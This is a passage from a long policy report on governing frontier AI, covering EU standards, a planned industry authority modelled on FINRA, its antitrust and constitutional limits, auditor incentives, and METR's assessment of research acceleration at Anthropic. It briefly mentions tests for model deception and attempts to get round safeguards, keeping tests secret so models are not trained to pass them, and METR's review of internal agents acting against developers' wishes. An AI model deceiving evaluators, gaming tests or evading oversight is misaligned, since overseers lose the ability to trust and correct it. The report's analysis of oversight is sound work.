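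Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three. Trahan was still talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original version of FRONTIER. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make hearings more likely, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

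### Whether regulators can refuse a weak text

The main worry about all these arrangements is that companies will define their own legal duties. The usual reply is that a regulator can reject or replace a weak text.

The European Commission has some oversight of the standards that support the EU's AI Act. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the AI Office signalled in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. That standard stayed out of the EU's programme of harmonised standards, despite pressure from large companies. The Commission has also told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe JTC 21, the committee drafting the European standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Even after the Commission has cited a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then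 restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission can advise the committee and reject its standard but can't rewrite it, and the standards bodies remain responsible for the technical content. Rejecting a late standard also leaves companies without guidance just before the law applies. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but when JTC 21 missed two deadlines, the EU postponed the high-risk rules instead. The power to replace weak standards puts little pressure on a committee if the regulator has no replacement ready.

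The Commission also knows little about who writes the standards. When the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them. Without this information, officials can still judge a text, but they would find it harder to notice that several supposedly separate national positions came from one company. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

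The worry applies less to the Code of Practice, because independent experts wrote it and the Commission had to judge it adequate. Companies still had indirect influence. The code would have been of little use if nobody signed it, so the drafters had a reason to avoid terms that would drive most developers away. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the drafters did not give companies everything they wanted.

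In California, each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can't reject one for being too lax. It can only punish a developer for not publishing a framework, for breaking it or for lying about it. But developers also get less protection than they would from a European standard, because publishing a framework doesn't create a presumption that their models are safe. Someone harmed by a model can still sue, and the court need not accept the developer's view of how much care was enough.

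Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and require companies to meet the resulting standards. These could draw on the best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments, and would include minimum safety measures. This would use the companies' expertise while preventing each from choosing its own minimum. Europe's experience suggests adding a deadline. If the standards committee missed it, the agency's own draft would take effect.

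## The planned industry authority for frontier AI and its legal limits

Two of the bills before Congress would put private verification organisations under a government regulator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to start their own standards body with no government regulator over it, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokers. But FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, which obliges brokers to join and lets a government agency approve or change its rules. The AI companies' body would have no equivalent law. Competition law would also limit what its members could agree on, and the body would face constitutional challenges if Congress later gave it powers like FINRA's.

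### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The US government was already intervening in model releases when the idea of an industry authority gained support. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI also changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

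On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable system in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. An industry-funded standards body would test frontier models under federal oversight, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Mark Thomas had suggested a similar body in Lawfare in April, and Google had adopted the FINRA structure in a June policy paper.

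Under Hassabis's proposal, a model would go through these steps:

1. The body sets benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and updates them regularly.
2. The developer voluntarily shares its model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
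4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US.

The body would at first consult developers when writing its tests, but it would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and wanted a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. They did not all want the same kind of body. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out in an interview with Lawfare that Amodei had proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency.

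The administration was considering a plan similar to Hassabis's. In Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, unnamed people familiar with the matter said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. It was unclear what tests the regulator would run or who would pay for it.

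An agency other than the SEC could have supervised the authority. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. But Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, lists similar arrangements in futures trading, electricity grids and horse racing, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the one for grids. Thomas would build the AI supervisor around CAISI, the government's testing centre, because the SEC lacks the expertise to judge cyber or biological threats.

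The federal plan reportedly stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies continued without it, and on 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body without government oversight. Much of the public information about the plan comes from anonymous sources.

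| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI's statement of 15 September |
| They were already in talks when Amodei called for joint testing and auditing on 12 September | Unnamed sources, in The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* |
| The body would have no government oversight and would start by early 2027 | Unnamed sources, in The Information |
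| Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unnamed sources, in The Information |
| It would set standards for tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors | Later press reports, summarised by Stan |

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the authority had started work or chosen a chief executive. Its three founders had signed the White House accord, which commits them to hire outside auditors. If the authority goes ahead as described, it could certify the auditors of the companies that created it.

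### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private corporation, but US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so they cannot resign over its rules and keep trading. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) reports that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and that membership was not generally compulsory until 1983.

If FINRA wants brokers to explain their fees more clearly, its staff draft a rule and its board approves the text. FINRA then sends the rule to the SEC, which normally asks for public comments before deciding whether to approve it. The SEC can also add to or delete FINRA's existing rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, so the industry governors cannot outvote the rest.

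Once the rule is in force, FINRA's examiners check whether firms follow it. They can demand records and question staff. If they find that a firm has hidden its fees, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. FINRA also runs the exams that brokers must pass. It refers suspected fraud and insider trading to the SEC, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA’s Sky Isn’t Falling (Just Yet)*.

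The government once had a much smaller part in regulating the securities industry. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, recounts that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Congress extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and their association later became FINRA. But this system left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the self-regulatory bodies' rules.

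### FINRA's record

Even with these powers, FINRA has not kept dishonest advisers out of the business. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examines the disclosure records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Of these advisers, 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many found work at another firm in the industry, often one that already employed more offenders than usual.

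The study shows that discipline by one firm achieves less if its competitors will hire the offender. An AI developer that dismissed a manager for hiding test results could have the same problem. The study does not show that brokers would behave just as badly without FINRA, because it has no comparable industry without it.

FINRA's critics think it is too lenient with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said some large brokers found its fines cheaper than complying. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring or defend securities cases, so it may have an interest in such findings, but it used public information that others can check.

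Researchers could do this work because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, including customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award. A FINRA for AI would need a similar public record of incidents and failed tests. A member-run body could keep one without a new law, but nothing reported about the planned authority suggests it will.

### What the planned authority lacks

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the authority that the three companies reportedly plan.

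| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Most brokers who deal with the public | Nobody at first; later, any developer releasing a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC | Not specified, but the body would be under federal oversight | Nobody in government |
| Who governs | 12 public and 10 industry governors | A board including independent experts and open-source representatives | Not known |
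| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Not known |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | The body, with government agencies and outside auditors | Probably auditors that the authority certifies |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | None announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | None announced |

The planned authority's most important weakness is that it could not make membership compulsory. xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer could stay out and keep selling models, and a founding company could leave when a rule became expensive. An expelled company would lose the authority's endorsement but not its right to do business. The nuclear industry's own inspectors could rely on a regulator with the power to close a reactor, but the authority would have no equivalent regulator to back it.

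The companies could fill some of the gaps by contract. Each could agree to let examiners in, pay a fixed penalty for a breach and send disputes to an arbitrator. Customers could also insist on certified models. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy only from developers that follow standards approved by CAISI, so those that ignored the standards would lose federal sales even without a new law. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the founding companies would be setting their own penalties.

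The small number of developers would cause problems even for a body with legal powers. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can expel one without noticeably affecting its budget or the supply of brokers. A body with five or six large members would depend on each of them for money and expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so the Frontier Model Forum's operating revenue for fiscal 2025 would have paid for three. A testing body would need far more money than the Forum has, and the companies funding it could threaten to stop.

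### Competition law and shared standards

US competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies may still set standards together, because a common plug or safety test can help customers compare products. But they may break the law if some of them use a standard to keep a rival out. The Supreme Court decided two well-known cases of this kind in the 1980s.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel had a new version with a time delay. An executive of the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the society's committee on the relevant part of its boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee, and its chairman wrote a reply suggesting that a device with a delay was unsafe. The manufacturer's salespeople then used the reply to dissuade customers from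 buying Hydrolevel's version. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak with its authority, even though the society had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it.

An AI authority would probably have to borrow engineers from its members, which would expose it to the same risk. For example, a small developer might ask whether its way of monitoring agents meets the standard, and an engineer on loan from a competitor might wrongly answer no. If customers then dropped the developer, it could sue the authority as well as the competitor. The authority could reduce the risk by requiring staff to declare their interests and by having someone without a stake review each ruling.

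*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a packed vote on an electrical code. Indian Head made plastic conduit for electrical wiring and wanted the code to allow it. Makers of steel conduit paid for 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Many state and local governments routinely turned the code into law, so the steel companies argued that packing the meeting was a form of lobbying, which the law protects. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake. It added that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents interested companies from biasing the result.

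The AI equivalent might be a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply easily, but a company that lets anyone download its models could not, because it cannot recall the copies. The rule has a genuine safety rationale, but it would also remove competitors from the market. A court would want to know who voted for it and what evidence they had. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect.

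Congress gave standards bodies some protection from competition law in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. A court must weigh the benefits and harms of a qualifying body's standards work rather than condemn it automatically. If the body has notified the government of its work, anyone who wins a case against it can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The protection covers testing against a standard as well as writing it.

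To qualify, however, a body must follow procedures based on openness, balance, due process, consensus and appeals. Much the same features distinguish a formal standard from a consortium's document. A group of three developers that voted on rules in private would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the Act protects only the organisation, and participating companies could still face triple damages. The founders therefore have a legal as well as a public reason to give outsiders a real say.

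### Agreements to slow down

A company can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but an agreement between competitors to delay theirs is much riskier because it limits what customers can buy and relieves each company of the pressure to improve. Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. A timetable worked out between the companies could count as an agreement, though public support for a general slowdown does not.

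The courts have rejected safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The US government also accused car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. In a 1969 settlement, the car makers admitted nothing but agreed not to restrain one another's work on the equipment. AI companies that agreed to a delay would argue that theirs was good for safety, whereas the car makers' was bad for public health, but the 1978 ruling makes it doubtful that a court would accept the distinction.

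The legality of an agreement between the companies would depend largely on its terms. If three developers agreed that none of them would release a more capable model before 1 June, they would be restricting output directly, and a court might condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. They could instead agree that each will release a model only after it passes a published cyber test. A developer with good safeguards could then release in March while a careless one waited until August, so they would still compete, including on safety. A court would probably weigh the benefits of that agreement against its harms. But if the companies set the pass mark so high that they knew nobody could reach it before June, the agreement would start to resemble the first one.

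A private authority would therefore find it hard to coordinate a slowdown, a power Hassabis wanted the standards body to have. Thomas recommends that Congress exempt coordination on safety from competition law. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law mainly about supplies for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from competition claims. Both options need the government's involvement, which the companies' plan reportedly leaves out.

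### Private power and the Constitution

Giving the authority legal powers would raise a different problem, because US courts have long held that Congress cannot simply hand government power to private parties. This principle is called the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for coal companies that disagreed. Four years later it upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission made the final decision. A private body may therefore help regulate an industry if a public official remains in charge.

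The doctrine then lay largely unused. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Alpine Securities Corp. v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), suggests that it could be described as "dead to both academia and the courts" until Alpine, a broker, challenged FINRA. Alpine faced a fast-track expulsion that would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) reports that in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that expelling Alpine before SEC review probably violated the doctrine. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only expulsion without prior review, so FINRA could go on writing rules and examining firms.

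For AI, the timing of government review would matter most when a private body blocked a release. Suppose Congress created a FINRA for AI and it failed a model a week before launch. If the decision took effect immediately, a private organisation would have kept a product worth billions off the market before any public official had reviewed the decision. If the developer could release the model while it appealed, the model might cause harm before the appeal ended. Frazier suggests that Congress should set fixed deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it waits.

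Frazier's broader worry is that the constitutional remedy would remove the main reason for self-regulation, which is that a private body can act faster than an agency. The more power the body has, the more approvals, hearings and appeals the courts will require, until it may be as slow as the agency it was supposed to improve on. In *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026), whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier accepts that there is a serious case for giving private experts regulatory authority, since the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But advocates of this approach may underestimate how often such arrangements have failed.

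Frazier would therefore divide the work of developing tests and auditing developers among several private bodies, each specialising in one kind of risk. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. A private body could impose penalties or block a release only if a government agency promptly reviewed its decision. Otherwise, only the government could do so. This arrangement would make the constitutional problem easier to manage, but a single dangerous model could fall under several bodies, and developers might look for the most lenient one. Frazier recognises this second risk and wants CAISI to set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

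Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan argues that people who enforce federal law must be officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes, often with the Senate's approval, and that FINRA's staff are not. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA. If the courts accepted the argument, Congress could not fix the problem just by adding SEC review.

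These constitutional objections do not apply to a purely voluntary authority, because the government has given it no power. That may be an advantage of the companies' plan, but it also means any developer could ignore the authority. If Congress later made membership compulsory, the objections would apply, and the authority would need a government supervisor that it had not been designed to have.

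### Competing designs

Supporters of self-regulation disagree about who should control the body. Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors so that no company has a seat of its own, and each independent candidate would need majority support from both groups. This should produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry governors reject a candidate they considered too strict.

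Thomas also thinks a private board would protect against political interference, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not dismiss the board. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. Independence from the president is worth having, but it does not make the authority independent of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

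In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Public governors would only partly solve this problem, because they can acquire conflicts of interest after joining the board. Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs from the start: defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools, and evaluating models. AI companies would not fund the definition of safety, but they could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, the benchmark consortium.

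The planned authority would also face problems that FINRA never had to solve. Because it would see every frontier model before release, it would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Outside evaluators now see only what each company chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. Allied governments may also be reluctant to accept an American industry body's verdict on models that their own citizens use.

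Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, draws on lessons from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*. He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could play a narrow role but argues that it could never replace public oversight. He is particularly concerned that AI rules will favour a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published the article on its website. The institute's president, Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), is less accommodating. In *Fear Itself*, she argues that public fear of AI is no excuse for letting companies regulate themselves, and she wants workers and civil society to have a say in how companies develop AI.

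A voluntary body could still develop reliable tests while Congress debates, and a law could later make them compulsory, as Hassabis proposed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. The companies' reported plan has no timetable for making it mandatory. The plan may also weaken the pressure for a law, since legislators could treat the authority as a reason to wait.

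Funding will be difficult under any of these designs. If the companies may not fund the work of defining safety, the government or charities must, and Congress can cut an agency's budget whenever its priorities change. Thomas suggests a compulsory charge on companies that sell computing power, which would spread the cost across everyone who uses AI and give each developer less leverage. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that computing power, so they would still pay a large share, but they could not withhold the money when they disliked a test result.

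## How independent verification works and where it falls short

The planned industry authority would certify auditors, the White House accord commits companies to hire them, and two of the bills in Congress would license organisations to do similar work. But an audit can fail to expose a false safety claim if the company picks a lenient auditor, limits what the auditor sees, or decides what the public may read. An experiment with pollution auditors in India measured how much the first problem matters. AI developers have begun giving outsiders access, though largely on terms the developers set.

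### The steps of an audit

A developer might promise to test every model for cyberattack skills and withhold any that scores above a set limit. If it hires a firm to check whether it has kept the promise, it can get a favourable report even without bribery.

A developer can interview three verification firms and hire the least demanding one, which knows that next year's contract depends on the developer's goodwill. The contract might require the firm to check only whether the developer ran its tests, so the firm has no reason to mention that the tests were too easy. The developer might then give the firm the version of the model that customers use, which refuses to write attack code. The firm would learn how well the refusals work, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them.

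Once the firm has written its report, the developer's lawyers can strike out paragraphs as trade secrets. If the contract also forbids the firm to mention the cuts, readers won't know that anything is missing. The board might get the full report while the public gets a one-page summary. And if the report finds that the model scored above the limit, the developer can raise the limit and release the model anyway.

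| Question | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company | A regulator or a common fund |
| What criteria apply? | The company followed its own procedure | The procedure also meets an outside standard |
| What can the auditor see? | What customers see | Internal records, staff, and models without safeguards |
| Who may edit the report? | The company, in secret | The company may cut secrets, but the auditor discloses the cuts |
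| Who reads it? | Company executives | The public, with a full version for a regulator |
| What follows a bad finding? | Whatever the company decides | A consequence fixed in advance |

A small model shows why the first question matters so much. An auditor who writes a falsely favourable report keeps the client, worth v in future fees, and saves m by not doing the measurements properly. Someone rechecks the work with probability p, and an auditor caught lying suffers a loss of L, for example by losing a licence. An auditor who cares only about money will be honest if

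v + m ≤ pL

In an invented example, v is $400,000, m is $100,000 and L is $2 million. The auditor will be honest only if someone rechecks at least 25% of the reports. If the client has no say in who gets next year's work, v falls to zero, and rechecking 5% is enough.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by a private environmental auditor. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

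The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and took the same readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

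The researchers also had engineers recheck plants audited under the old system to test the auditors' reports. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot and dust), but the engineers' readings put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were bunched just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

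Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new system's incentives, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old system's false reports.

The plants also cut their emissions of several air and water pollutants by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. The regulator mostly reserved severe penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

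The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random, for example, might have achieved little without the rechecks. But the experiment is unusually strong evidence that the whole package worked, because the researchers chose at random which plants it applied to. The studies of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, did not compare randomly chosen groups.

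### What carries over to AI

AI auditors would face the same temptation as the pollution auditors in Gujarat, and probably a stronger one. An auditor there who lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others, but an auditor of frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients. Central payment would be easy to copy, for instance through the charge on computing power that Mark Thomas proposed for an industry regulator.

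Randomly assigning auditors would be harder, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and a developer might reasonably object to revealing its secrets to a new auditor every year. A regulator could instead keep a short list of qualified auditors for each kind of risk, choose one at random and keep it in place for two or three years.

The rechecks depended on a measurement that two competent engineers could repeat and get roughly the same answer. Some AI tests can be repeated this way: a second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on a stored copy of the same model, with the same prompts and tools, and compare the scores. But whether a company's safeguards are adequate is a judgement, so no evaluator can recheck it like this. Evaluators may also disagree in good faith about a dangerous ability, because one of them may be better at getting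 the model to show it.

Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could close a plant. Most countries have neither for AI, so an honest audit might change less there. A company with a bad report would worry mainly about how customers, investors and the press would react.

### Assurance levels

Audits vary so much in depth that readers learn little from the word "audit" alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

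At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

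Suppose a developer wants to hide a bad test result. At AAL-1, it can leave that result out of what it gives the auditor. At AAL-2, the auditor can interview the staff who ran the tests and check how much computing power they used, so the auditor is more likely to notice the omission. But the developer could still coach its staff and edit its records. Only at AAL-4 would the auditor be confident of catching this kind of deception.

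AI companies also change their models and the software around them constantly, so an audit can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the product and a fresh review after each major release or serious incident. That would be expensive, but if a company releases a model every two months, a yearly audit would mostly describe models that customers no longer use.

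Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and its lead author's institute promotes frontier AI auditing, so they have an interest in more audits. Even so, their own scale rates current audits at the bottom, which is poor publicity for those audits.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the formal standard for managing AI work. It chooses and pays the certifier. The certifier reads the company's policies and risk assessments, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the policies and assessments. Certificates under ISO management standards normally last three years, with a shorter check each year.

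A valid certificate shows that the company had a working management system for the activities in the certificate's scope at the time of the audit. A buyer should read the scope first, because it may cover only one product or office. The buyer should also ask which of the standard's controls the company has left out and why. The company normally keeps the full audit report private.

Accreditation addresses part of the problem found in Gujarat, because an accreditation body can suspend a certifier that does careless work. But the certifier still wants to keep the client. The certificate is also hard to place on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, because it covers the organisation, not its models' abilities.

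### Testing by governments

CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK test AI models directly. Neither depends on fees from developers, so a developer can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. Both also have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor might lack.

Government tests have led to repairs. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which an attacker could have combined with another weakness to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The government and the company have the same interest in fixing flaws like these, because no developer wants criminals to hijack its product.

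*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. The institute's voluntary arrangements with developers do not guarantee that it will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when their safety assessments differ. In 2025, Google reportedly gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model.

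The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, legal powers to access models, and powers to restrict or halt a model's release. The three are needed together because a right to test a model achieves little if nobody can act on the result, and a power to halt a release is dangerous without good evidence. The committee also notes that most leading developers are based in the US and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could still make access a condition of selling a model in the UK, though a developer might then release its models there late or not at all.

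CAISI has a similar weakness, because the people who run its tests cannot impose export controls like those that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026. CAISI can test openly available models without asking anyone, and in 2025 it tested models from DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may well be right, but CAISI also aims to promote American AI, so a foreign developer has some reason to want a second opinion.

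Neither institute normally examines how a company makes its decisions. A government test may show that a model can break into a network, but not whether the company's managers knew this or what they did about it.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator, has examined a developer's internal operations more deeply. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can check them.

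#### Choice, payment and access

Anthropic chose METR, as a client would choose any auditor. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR also had plenty of other funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It was therefore financially freer to offend Anthropic than most auditors in Gujarat were to offend a plant.

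METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling this access unprecedented. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the assessment, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

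This resembles AAL-2 in its access to company records and staff. It could not have ruled out deception. After a review in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic tried to do this.

#### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence it could publish is that a score combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

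At the bottom of that range there is hardly any acceleration, so the published evidence is inconclusive. METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

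METR did negotiate the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know they are taking much of the case on trust. According to Brinsa, METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a leading developer trains its models would help its competitors, and a faster race would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything useful about a company's research, and Anthropic decides when it applies. A third party could have judged each redaction instead.

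Not all reviews are redacted this heavily. In the spring, METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Companies may be more willing to reveal how they monitor their agents than how fast their research is moving.

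The assessment was still more informative than any an outsider could have done alone. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. That argument became much harder to sustain given the test scores of unreleased models, which became known only because METR had access.

#### The dispute over the risk report

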